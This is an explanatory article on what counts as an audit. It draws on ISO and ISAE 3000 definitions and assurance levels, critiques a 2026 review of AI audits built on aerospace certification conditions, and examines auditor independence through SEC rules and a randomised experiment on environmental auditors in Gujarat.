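# Three conditions for a legitimate audit: independence, a standard, and system-level testing, and how far AI audits meet them

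## What makes an assessment an audit?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, in which an auditor gathers evidence and judges how far the system or organisation meets stated requirements. Financial auditing is the best-known model. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and food also undergo various kinds of outside inspection. Lawmakers have recently started to ask for something similar in AI. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for instance, requires a "bias audit" of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion.

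Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications. To benchmark it, the company can run the program on a few thousand old applications, count how often the ranking agrees with what recruiters decided at the time, and publish the score. The score tells engineers whether this version beats the last one. But the company chose the applications, the measure and when to publish, and a rejected applicant who reads the score cannot tell what score would have counted as a failure.

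Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on audits they performed under the New York law to describe how an audit of the same tool would work, in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. The auditor starts with written criteria derived from the law, including how the company must have tested for disparate impact (a much lower selection rate for one group of applicants than for another). The auditor then learns how the tool works, collects the company's documents, decides whether the evidence satisfies each criterion and issues a result, at least part of which becomes public.

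An auditor need not run any new tests. In the version that Lam and colleagues develop, the company does the testing and the auditor judges its quality. They reason that someone who runs a test may be unable to judge it impartially, but concede that an auditor who tests the tool directly is less likely to rubber-stamp it. In both cases, the benchmark score can still serve as one piece of evidence. The audit adds criteria fixed beforehand, an examiner who is not responsible for the product, a record of the evidence, and a conclusion that other people can rely on.

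### The ISO definition

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" in which an auditor gathers objective evidence and judges, without bias, how far it satisfies the audit criteria. ISO standards in many fields share this definition. It appears in ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management, now in its fifth edition as ISO's *Quality management* (2026), and in ISO 19011, a guide to auditing. The fourth edition of ISO 19011, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), replaced the 2018 text in May 2026. It mainly added guidance on remote auditing and did not change the definition's wording.

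"Systematic" means that the auditor works to a plan. "Independent" means only that the work is done by people "not being responsible for the object audited", according to the notes that accompanied the 2015 definition, which are reproduced in ERA's *Audit*, a glossary page of the European Union Agency for Railways. "Documented" means that the process leaves a record. Not all definitions include this word. ISO 19011 adds it to the ISO 9000 wording, and the definition that ERA quotes from a 2024 standard on asset management refers only to a "systematic and independent process".

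ISO defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. An auditor may get it by observation, measurement, testing or other means. The auditor then compares it with the audit criteria, which are requirements that can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. An AI developer's safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them) could therefore serve as audit criteria, even if its requirements were weak. To determine the extent to which the criteria are met, the auditor records a finding of conformity or nonconformity for each one, then reaches a conclusion by weighing all the findings together in light of the audit's purpose.

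ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee, the organisation under audit. In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself or has someone do it on its behalf. For the hiring tool, the auditor could be the developer's compliance department or a consultancy the developer hired to do the same job. A second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the auditee, such as an employer considering buying the tool. A third-party audit is done by an independent auditing organisation or a public authority.

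ISO therefore counts internal audits as audits. The guide concentrates on first- and second-party audits, and the requirements for third-party certification are in another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The draft of the current edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), recommends that internal auditors be independent of the function they audit "if practicable", and acknowledges that in a small organisation it may not be. The definition does not settle whether outsiders can accept an internal audit as legitimate.

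ISO 19011 is a guide to auditing management systems, the policies, roles and processes that an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. A trained AI model is not a management system, but ISO permits other uses of the guide if the auditors give special thought to the competence they need and the objectives they have to achieve.

A third-party audit can lead to certification, a third party's formal statement that an organisation, process or product meets a standard. The certificate rests on the audit, but an audit can end without one. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is itself competent and impartial. Both exist for AI, at least for the way organisations manage it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) identifies ISO/IEC 42006:2025 as the standard that specifies who may audit and certify AI management systems. Such a certificate covers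 how the organisation works and does not assess a particular model.

### Assurance and its five elements

Accountants describe the same activity from the viewpoint of the report's reader, who wants assurance, meaning justified confidence in something he or she cannot check. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015) contains the text of ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for engagements of this type. Accountants have separate standards for auditing financial statements. They would call their examination of a sustainability report, a firm's compliance with a law or an AI product an "assurance engagement", though much of this work would count as auditing in ISO's vocabulary. ISAE 3000 sets out how the practitioner (the person who carries out the engagement) must work, but not the criteria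 that the examined organisation has to meet.

ICAEW, the English and Welsh institute of chartered accountants, lists five elements of an assurance engagement. The first is a relationship between three parties: the practitioner, the party responsible for what the practitioner examines, and the intended users of the report. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party. With the hiring tool, the developer is the responsible party, and the users might be employers, applicants and city officials. ICAEW also accepts an engagement in which a company's managers are responsible for an operation and its board reads the report, so accountants too allow some assurance within a single organisation.

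The second element is a subject matter that can be identified and measured consistently. The selection rates that the tool produced for each group of applicants over a given year would meet this requirement more easily than "the fairness of the tool". The third is a set of suitable criteria, which ISAE 3000 requires to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to the intended users. The fourth is enough evidence of appropriate quality. The fifth is a written report that names the criteria, summarises the work, states a clear conclusion and carries the practitioner's signature.

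If the preconditions are missing and the client cannot fix this, the practitioner must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it, and even then the report may not claim to follow ISAE 3000. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence during the work must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. A company that publishes its own benchmark score has no such obligations. Neither does a consultant, because ISAE 3000 treats consulting as a different service, whose results are generally for the client's use alone.

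ISAE 3000 also distinguishes direct engagements, in which the practitioner measures the subject matter, from attestation engagements, in which someone else has measured it and the practitioner examines the result. Lam and colleagues describe a similar choice between testing a hiring tool and reviewing the developer's tests.

### How much confidence an audit gives

ISAE 3000 defines "engagement risk" as the chance that the practitioner (here, the auditor) reaches an inappropriate conclusion about information that contains a material misstatement, meaning one serious enough to matter to the users. It allows two levels of assurance, which differ in how far the practitioner's work reduces that risk.

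| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptably low | Higher, but acceptable in the circumstances |
| Work | Includes tests of whether controls operate, where the auditor relies on them | May lean on questions to staff and comparisons of figures, with fewer items examined |
| Form of conclusion | Positive: the information meets the criteria in all material respects | Negative: nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that it does not |
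| Warning to readers | None about the level of assurance | The report must say that assurance is substantially lower than under a reasonable engagement |

For the hiring tool, an auditor doing a limited assurance engagement might interview the data team and check for unusual changes in selection rates between quarters. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor would probably also sample applications, repeat the calculation and test whether the company's safeguards had worked in practice. The two conclusions can sound alike, but "we found nothing wrong" is a much weaker statement when the auditor has checked less.

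Limited assurance ranges from a level that raises users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential" to one just short of reasonable assurance. ISAE 3000 gives no percentages for these levels and leaves them to professional judgement. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors have limited time and money and so generally work from samples, which may miss a clever fraud. Auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and what the auditor undertook to do.

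*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a finer scale, with four AI Assurance Levels, for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI. The auditor depends heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but can rule out materially significant deception by the company at the highest. The paper equates the second level with reasonable assurance and describes the first as the peak of current practice, so by this scale even the best AI audits at the start of 2026 fell short of reasonable assurance. The third and fourth levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

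### What people call an audit in AI

The same paper gives the clearest definitions for AI. An evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

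With the hiring tool, measuring selection rates is evaluation, and checking the developer's statement that it removed applicants' names from the training data is verification. Someone could do both competently without performing an audit, if nobody had decided what counted as acceptable or if the work ended in a memo with no conclusion others could use.

Brundage and colleagues leave independence out of this general definition and require it only for "frontier AI auditing", the practice they advocate. A third party must carry out such an audit, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The access requirement adds substantially to independence, because someone with no conflicts of interest who can only type questions into a public chatbot may still be unable to find out how the company trained it or which test results the company withheld.

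In practice, the word "audit" is used much more loosely. Lam and colleagues found it applied to tests by journalists and civil society groups with no inside access to a system, checks by a developer's own staff before release, "collaborative" work by outside teams without safeguards against conflicts of interest, and examinations by outsiders who had both access and safeguards. The journalists mostly call their work analysis or investigation, though researchers cite them as model auditors.

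Such investigations have exposed real flaws in deployed systems, and their independence is rarely in doubt. Lam and colleagues nonetheless exclude them from their definition of an audit because the investigators lack access. Authorities disagree on how to classify a company's review of its own product. If the reviewers are not responsible for the product and work from stated criteria, ISO would call the result a first-party audit. Lam and colleagues regard internal audits as self-assessment and reserve the term "criterion audit" for external work. A team that reviews its own product without criteria has done an evaluation rather than an audit by anyone's definition. Lam and colleagues also exclude risk and impact assessments, which typically end in an open list of concerns, whereas an external audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that its readers can act on.

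Because the label "audit" guarantees so little, a stricter test is useful. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of AI audits, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) take three conditions from aerospace practice. The auditor must be independent of the auditee and come from outside it. The audit must follow a systematic and traceable process under a standard or certification framework. Where a risk arises from how parts, people and surroundings interact, the evidence must come from tests of the whole system.

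The requirement for independence is stricter than ISO's definition because it excludes internal audits. The requirement for a standard is also stricter, because ISO would let an auditor use a company's private policy as the criteria. The ISO definition has no counterpart to the requirement for system-level testing, and ISAE 3000 comes closest with its general requirement that evidence be appropriate.

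## Where do the three conditions come from, and how do AI audits score on them?

The review that set out the three conditions starts with the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to poor integration, meaning that parts of the aircraft, and the people responsible for them, did not work together properly. The flight-control software had changed without adequate review, and the pilots lacked the training to counter its errors.

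The reviewers think AI products could fail in similar ways, because many combine a model from one company with data, software and staff from others. Aerospace has had dedicated audits of integration since the 1960s. The reviewers therefore asked which features make those audits credible, and whether AI audits that cover more than the model share them.

### Two wordings of the conditions

Davis and colleagues state the conditions twice. They first write that aerospace certification requires "independent, external auditors", "systematic and traceable processes in accordance with a standard or certification framework", and "evidence tested at the same level as the requirements and faults themselves". When they later score AI audits, they ask only that the auditor be independent, that the work show "systematic adherence to a standard or certification", and that risks arising at the system level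 receive a "system-level evaluation".

Dropping "external" makes little difference, because the discussion that follows still requires an auditor who is both external and independent. Dropping "traceable" matters more, because an auditor could cite a standard without leaving a traceable record, which an outsider needs to follow how the auditor got from the evidence to the conclusion.

The biggest change is to system-level testing. Under the original wording, the evidence has to match the level of the requirement, so a requirement on a single sensor calls for a test of that sensor, and a requirement on the whole aircraft calls for a test of the aircraft. The later wording covers only system-level risks and accepts "evaluation" where the earlier one required tested evidence. If hospital staff filled in a questionnaire about how they would use a diagnostic tool, that might count as an evaluation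 of the system, even though nobody had tested anything. The reviewers themselves say audits carry higher expectations of assurance than evaluations, so the later wording is easier to satisfy.

### What the aerospace sources support

The reviewers cite two papers for the conditions. One is Winter's *System Integration Testing for Unintended Behaviors in Flight-Critical Aerospace Applications* (2020), a five-page conference paper that is also the source of their list of common integration faults. Because the paper is about testing, it is a natural source for a rule about system-level tests, but a less obvious one for who should audit or by what standard.

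The other is Pop, Titu and Pop's *Enhancing Aerospace Industry Efficiency and Sustainability* (2023), which is mostly about how aircraft parts manufacturers can manage quality and adopt digital manufacturing. Its one short paragraph on auditing describes an audit as a "systematic, independent, and documented process". ISO's definition uses the same adjectives and allows internal audits, which Pop and colleagues list among a company's ordinary support processes. They also describe aircraft manufacturers auditing their own suppliers, which ISO would call second-party audits. The paper does support the requirement for a standard, since it explains that companies audit their processes against the industry's quality-management standard and can obtain certification to it. It contains no rule that system-level faults need system-level tests.

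Aviation regulation is a better source. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), audits the manufacturers it has approved to make aircraft and parts. Under the FAA's *Certificate Management of Production Approval Holders* (2026), the agency's own engineers, inspectors and test pilots carry out full audits of a manufacturer's quality system, and none of them may help audit a facility that employed them in the previous two years. They audit against federal regulations and record each failure under one of nearly 190 standard codes. A high-volume manufacturer that the agency also rates as high risk gets at least 18 audits a year at the sites where it or its suppliers make parts, plus a full quality-system audit at least every two years.

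The same regime also relies on the manufacturer's own work. The FAA's *Production Under 14 CFR Part 21, Subparts F, G, K, and O* (2009), which explains the regulations to manufacturers, lists internal audits among the 14 elements a quality system must have. The manufacturer must also have procedures for flight-testing each aircraft it produces, unless it exports the aircraft unassembled. The FAA expects to approve those procedures.

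In aerospace, the government supplies an outside auditor and the criteria, while the manufacturer tests the whole aircraft. The reviewers look for all three features in a document about a single AI audit, which is arguably a harder test. The FAA's production audits check only whether the manufacturer builds what the agency approved. They do not re-examine the approved design, so a factory that follows a flawed design could still pass.

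### Does the FAA require AS9100 training?

Davis and colleagues cite FAA certification as an example of an established regime, writing that its third-party auditors must complete training in AS9100, the aerospace industry's quality-management standard. Their source is the International Aerospace Quality Group (IAQG), the industry body that developed the standard. The FAA's own documents do not support the claim.

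To audit quality systems for the FAA, a candidate needs relevant experience, such as eight years in aerospace manufacturing or design, or three years and a bachelor's degree in engineering or science. The candidate must then complete the agency's own course, pass a written examination and take part in at least two audits as a trainee. These requirements do not include AS9100. An archived FAA page, *Manufacturing Best Practices*, refers to an early revision of AS9100 and lists the standard among practices whose adoption is "entirely voluntary".

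The industry group, IAQG, also distinguishes the standard from the FAA's regulations. Its *9100:2016 (Rev D) vs FAA Part 21 Correlation Matrix* (2020) lists the standard's clauses beside the regulations, but warns readers not to treat them as exactly equivalent or assume that meeting one is an acceptable way of complying with the other. IAQG's *9100 2016 Series Clarification Table* (2024) says the regulations take precedence where the two conflict.

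A training requirement does exist, but in a separate scheme in which private certification bodies audit companies against AS9100. SRI is one such body, and its *AS9100D/AS9120B Aerospace Standard Supplement* requires its auditors to satisfy industry standard 9104/3 and defines the FAA separately, as a national authority. Quality Magazine, a trade publication, describes the training and practical experience that auditors go through before approval. Plexus International, which sells the courses, lists special training for aerospace auditors among the conditions for authorisation. It also reports that since June 2026 the IAQG, rather than regional bodies, has decided who may audit within the scheme.

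The mistake matters because the AS9100 scheme is a weaker model of independence than a government regulator. Quality Digest, another trade magazine, described it in 2007 as an "industry-controlled other party" arrangement, in which certification bodies carry out the audits but the IAQG's member companies control and oversee the system. Those members are large aerospace companies that buy from many of the suppliers being audited. As customers they have good reason to want strict audits, but they are not disinterested. In ISO's terms, the scheme falls somewhere between second- and third-party auditing. The reviewers' broader point still holds, since auditors must qualify before working in either scheme.

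### How the reviewers chose and read the documents

Davis and colleagues carried out a scoping review, which maps the literature on a topic, usually without pooling results. In November 2024 they searched six databases: Scopus, IEEE Xplore, ProQuest, Web of Science, EBSCOhost and WorldCat. AI researchers rarely use the term "system integration audit", so the reviewers searched for documents whose title or abstract contained both a term for AI and a form of the word "audit", then narrowed the results by hand.

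The databases returned 4,182 documents, and the reviewers added 77 from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. Screening software removed 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted papers, leaving 2,791. Three reviewers then judged the titles and abstracts. Two matching votes were enough to decide, and the reviewers discussed their disagreements. They agreed on 82% of the first 50. After reading the remaining documents in full, they kept 58.

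To qualify for the review, a document had to propose, conduct, support, improve or review an audit. The audit had to target an AI system rather than merely use one as a tool, and it had to examine integration or interaction beyond the model. The reviewers deliberately did not define "audit", so work could qualify even if it met no definition in ISO's or the accountants' standards.

They then coded the documents, labelling passages by theme so that they could compare and count them. In the first round, all the reviewers independently coded a random third of the corpus and agreed on a common set of labels. In the second, the lead reviewer coded all 58 documents, including the first third again. The percentages therefore depend on one person's reading for about two-thirds of the corpus. This is common in qualitative research, but it makes small differences between the percentages less reliable.

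### What the 58 documents contain

The corpus is largely academic, with 25 journal articles and 22 conference papers. Health care is the most common field, with 20 documents, followed by hiring, with seven. Only 17 documents deal with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. The reviewers report most results as percentages, which are converted to document counts in the table.

| What the documents do | Share reported | Documents out of 58 |
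|---|---|---|
| Propose an audit approach instead of applying an existing one | 65.5% | 38 |
| Divide the auditing among several roles | 65.5% | 38 |
| Involve the system's developers in the audit | 46.6% | 27 |
| Use the word "auditor" | 44.8% | 26 |
| Audit internally | "nearly 75%" | about 43 |
| Produce a pass/fail or other discrete result | 34.5% | 20 |
| Refer to an established standard or certification | "fewer than 5%" | 2 at most |

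The proposals come in more than 28 forms, including frameworks, scorecards, plug-ins and mobile applications. Across the corpus, auditors set out to assess 33 qualities, with an average of seven per document and 18 in one case. The most common are technical performance, in 40 documents, and transparency, in 33. Few documents cover the qualities that the reviewers consider specific to integration: six cover compatibility between connected parts, five cover completeness, and four cover oversight, meaning whether someone has clear authority over decisions.

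### Why the first two conditions fail

Davis and colleagues conclude that most participants in these audits are neither external nor independent, so that "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee". It is also hard to tell who is responsible, because the average document assigns auditing work to three roles. In a radiology audit they cite, by Mahajan and colleagues, a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reading every case in which the AI failed. Both probably learn a lot, and the radiologist may see errors that the data scientist would miss. But a hospital that wanted to rely on the result would still need to know which of them is responsible for it.

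Because there is no common standard, auditors can choose from 28 approaches and 33 qualities. Two auditors could examine the same product, reach opposite conclusions and both be right by their own criteria, so a buyer could not use the results to compare two products. The reviewers accept that many individual audits follow an orderly procedure, but object that the field has no common one. They conclude that the audits in the corpus "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits", which they attribute largely to the youth of the research field.

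The conclusion is probably right for this corpus, although some of the counts support it less directly than they seem to. Whether a document contains the word "auditor" depends partly on word choice, since outside researchers can examine a product independently without calling anyone an auditor, and a company can give that title to one of its own engineers. The reviewers do not report how many audits had an external, independent auditor, which is the number needed to assess independence.

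The nearest substitute is the reviewers' statement that nearly 75% of audits were internal, which appears only in their discussion and has no breakdown in the results. They also report that 15 documents involve outside vendors, which leaves 43, or 74.1% of the corpus. The match may be a coincidence, but if the reviewers did get their figure by subtraction, it would count the audits done without a vendor's help rather than the audits done internally. The corpus certainly contains some work by outsiders, including academic studies of TikTok, of Twitter/X's timelines and of British police forces' use of facial recognition.

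It is also unclear how many audits meet the condition on standards. The only matching figure in the results, 3.4% or two documents, counts audits that produce a standard or certification, not audits that judge a company against an existing standard. At least two documents do draw on existing standards. Knoblauch and Großmann take their notion of completeness from an ISO standard on data quality, and Ferrell and Anderegg discuss how to apply UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, to unmanned aircraft. The true count may therefore be somewhat higher than two, but it would have to be many times higher for most of the corpus to meet the condition.

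### Why the third condition was "readily met"

The reviewers say that, given their criteria, the audits "readily met" the condition on system-level evaluation. But they included a document only if the audit looked at integration or interaction beyond the model, so audits of a model alone, which would have failed the condition, were never scored. This score therefore mostly repeats the inclusion requirement, while the other two are findings about the documents.

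A reader also can't estimate how common system-level audits are by dividing 58 by the 2,791 documents left after duplicates and retractions were removed, because the reviewers rejected papers for other reasons too, such as AI being the tool rather than the subject of the audit.

The reviewers' criterion for including a document in the corpus was looser than the condition as they first worded it, because an audit of the link between two components, such as the data and the model, was enough to qualify. While 51 documents cover data or other inputs, only 30 cover deployment, when the system runs among real users. Where one AI system feeds another, the auditors mostly assessed the two separately and did not test the connection between them. Thirty-eight documents propose an approach, and some of these include a trial, but a framework that nobody has used yet provides no test evidence at any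 level.

The reviewers also say that many of the documents equate model performance with system performance. Their example is work by DeGrave and colleagues on AI that classifies images of possible melanomas. The reviewers object that DeGrave and colleagues claim to audit AI systems but measure only properties of the model, such as sensitivity, the share of true melanomas that it detects. A clinic's results also depend on the quality of its photographs and on whether its doctors act on the warnings, and sensitivity on a fixed set of images measures neither. By the reviewers' account, a document could enter the corpus as a system-level audit and still contain only model-level evidence, but they do not count how many did.

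The review therefore gives no usable score for the third condition. A usable score would require a broad sample of AI audits, including those that look only at models, and a record of whether the auditor's evidence for each risk came from the level where that risk arises.

### Whose audits the corpus leaves out

The review appeared in August 2026, but its search ended 21 months earlier, so the corpus contains almost nothing from a period in which AI auditing changed considerably. No document in the corpus could have used ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, or the proposal for frontier AI auditing that Brundage and colleagues published in 2026.

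The reviewers acknowledge that academic databases may under-represent industry, grassroots and community work. This probably affects the two failed conditions in particular. A firm that audits hiring tools for paying clients has little reason to publish in a journal, yet it may well be external to its clients and work from a fixed checklist. Academics have more to gain from proposing a new method than from applying an old one, which may help explain why the corpus contains so many approaches. The corpus may therefore make AI auditing look less standardised than it is in commercial practice. It could either understate or overstate auditors' independence, since commercial auditors depend on their clients for fees and many academics do not.

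The search terms also affected the results, because a search for forms of the word "audit" would miss much of the work of outside experts who test models for dangerous abilities. They often call this work "evaluation" or "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

Finally, the reviewers excluded standards published by ISO and by the engineering association IEEE because they judged these inaccessible or underdeveloped. That is an awkward choice for a review that asks whether audits follow a standard. The reviewers could count how many of the remaining documents cite a standard, but they could not tell from those documents whether a suitable one existed for the others to cite. If a 2021 paper on auditing medical AI cites no standard, its authors may have ignored the available ones, or none may have been suitable.

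## What makes an auditor independent, and does independence improve the audit?

An auditor can come from outside a company and still depend on it. Davis and colleagues require an auditor to be both external and independent, and the first is much easier to check. To judge independence, a reader has to know what the auditor would lose by reporting bad news and whether the company could cause that loss.

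### Ways to depend on an auditee

Suppose the developer of the hiring tool brings in an outside firm to audit it. Because the developer chooses the firm, audit firms that want such work may benefit from a reputation for leniency. The developer also pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm the next year or dismiss it sooner. These ties usually go together, but a regulator can separate them. If a city office chose the auditor and the developer only paid a fixed fee, the developer would have much less influence over the result.

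The firm may also sell the developer other services. If it earns more from consulting than from the audit, it could lose far more than the audit fee by failing the tool. If its consultants helped design the developer's fairness tests, the firm would also be auditing its own work, and even auditors who don't care about money can find it hard to see their own mistakes.

The auditor may also need the developer's permission to see records or to publish the report. So even an auditor with no financial ties to the developer may reach a correct conclusion that the public never sees.

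Personal ties can also make an auditor less independent, such as shares in the company, a relative who works there or hopes of a job there. In the extreme case, the company employs the examiner, as Boeing employed the people who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditing has the most detailed rules on these ties. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides who may audit companies that sell shares to the public. The stated aim of its rule, *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, is for auditors to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance".

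An auditor is independent in fact if nothing about the relationship with the client biases his or her judgement. Independence in appearance depends on what an informed outsider would think. The general standard in the SEC's auditor independence rule, quoted in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), combines the two. An accountant fails it if he or she is not "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude this. Since this investor knows the facts, a baseless rumour should not disqualify an auditor, but a secret relationship can.

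The SEC applied the idea strictly in a 1989 letter to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. It wrote that entering a profit-sharing venture with a client harms an auditor's independence even if the audit was objective.

Investors cannot observe an auditor's state of mind and rarely have the records to repeat the work, but they can find out who paid whom. The rules therefore mostly regulate relationships, in the hope that auditors without compromising ties will judge honestly. This approach is reasonable, though it may seem unfair to an honest auditor who has such ties. An auditor can also comply with every rule and still write a false report.

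### Safeguards in financial auditing

Many of the current US rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. According to FindLaw, the SEC adopted rules under the act in January 2003 that banned more types of non-audit service and made partners rotate off an audit more often. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects and disciplines audit firms under the SEC's supervision. The main safeguards address each form of dependence, but none removes it completely.

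| Form of dependence | Main US safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and dismissal | An audit committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires and oversees the auditor | The company still chooses |
| Payment | No fee may depend on the result | The company still pays |
| Repeat business | Individual partners must rotate | The audit firm can stay |
| Other services | The rules ban some, and the audit committee must approve others in advance | The firm can still sell approved services, such as tax work |
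| Auditing one's own work | No bookkeeping, valuations or design of financial systems for an audit client | The firm may have done such work for an earlier period that another firm audited |
| Access and publication | The company must file audited accounts with the SEC | The auditor still relies on the company for many records |

The SEC's staff interpret the ban on auditing one's own work broadly. Under their guidance, an auditor may not supply templates for a client's financial statements. It also may not translate the client's filings into English, because a translator has to choose accounting terms on management's behalf. An auditor cannot justify keeping a small subsidiary's books by saying the subsidiary is too small to matter, since deciding that is part of the audit. A firm that provided a banned service during one year can never re-audit that year's accounts, even if it has since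 become independent.

Some less obvious financial rules cover unpaid fees and liability. A client that owes its auditor large fees from previous years should generally pay them, or commit to a payment plan, before the next audit starts, because the auditor may otherwise want the client to stay in business long enough to pay. The auditor also loses its independence if the client agrees to protect it from liability for its own negligence, because the auditor would then have less to lose from careless work.

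An auditor can create a conflict of interest by going to work for a client. If a member of the audit team takes a post with influence over the client's accounts, the firm generally must wait at least a year before beginning another audit of that client. Partner rotation limits how familiar auditors become with a client. Under SEC staff guidance that PwC (2003) reproduces, the lead partner and the concurring partner, who reviews the lead partner's work, must leave after at most five years and stay away for five. Other audit partners may serve for up to seven years and must then stay away for two.

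Cooley's *PCAOB Staff Provides Guidance on Audit Committee Communications* explains that the PCAOB's Rule 3520 requires a firm to remain independent throughout the audit and the whole professional engagement, under both SEC and PCAOB criteria. The PCAOB's *Ethics & Independence* lists separate rules on contingent fees, tax services and what a firm must tell the audit committee about its independence.

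Detailed independence rules do not ensure that audit firms comply. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), published by TXCPA, the Texas society of accountants, criticises the SEC for amending its rules without considering whether firms obey the existing ones.

### Safeguards in certification

Certification bodies have a similar problem, because the company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the certifier. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, describes this income as a potential threat to impartiality. It also lists self-review, familiarity and intimidation as threats, and requires certification bodies to identify and manage such risks.

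The certification body may not sell consultancy on management systems, and a person who has advised a client should normally wait at least two years before auditing it. The auditor who did the work may not decide whether to grant the certificate, which reduces the influence of a friendly relationship with the client's staff. These measures work fairly well at preventing auditors from reviewing their own work. They do much less about the client choosing and paying its certifier, since a company that dislikes a strict certifier can look for a more lenient one.

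### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much it matters who selects and pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. When a private firm does the audit, the plant hires and pays the firm itself. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

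Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the existing rules.

For the treated plants, the researchers made four changes:

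- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool. The flat fee was 45,000 rupees per audit, then about US$900, which covered the average cost of doing the work properly.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
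- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to these "back-checks" received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter received 35,000, and the rest received 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the control plants. The auditors did not know that this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both arrangements. They chose these control plants partly to cover auditors who also worked at treated plants, so the sample was not purely random.

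The table restates the main result per 100 pollution readings. The figures are approximate because they combine estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for region.

| Out of 100 readings | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the back-check | 55.7 | 61.5 |
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 84.5 | 66.9 |
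| Difference: false reports of compliance | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Over the limit, according to the back-check | 44.3 | 38.5 |
| Over the limit, according to the auditor | 15.5 | 33.1 |

The regulator would have learned of about 16 violations out of 44 under the existing arrangement, and 33 out of 38 or 39 under the reforms. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 23 per 100 readings, or about 80%.

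The number of false reports is a net figure, so if some auditors reported a violation where the back-check found none, the true number of false passes was slightly higher. Pollution also varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker will sometimes disagree. But this variation should produce errors in both directions, and the errors in the control group overwhelmingly favoured the plants.

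The readings for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in boiler smoke, make innocent explanations even less likely. Auditors at control plants reported 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. At treated plants, 39% of auditors' readings fell in this range, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so the reforms reduced the practice but did not end it.

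To test whether the reforms simply attracted better auditors, Duflo and colleagues compared readings from the same audit firms under both arrangements (nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second). A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treated plants. The same firms were willing to report violations when the plant had not chosen them and someone might check their work.

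### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants in the treatment group. This difference was substantial because the readings varied enormously. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. A difference of 0.21 standard deviations would therefore be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

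The estimate is less certain than the result on false reporting. It depends a good deal on a few extremely dirty control plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

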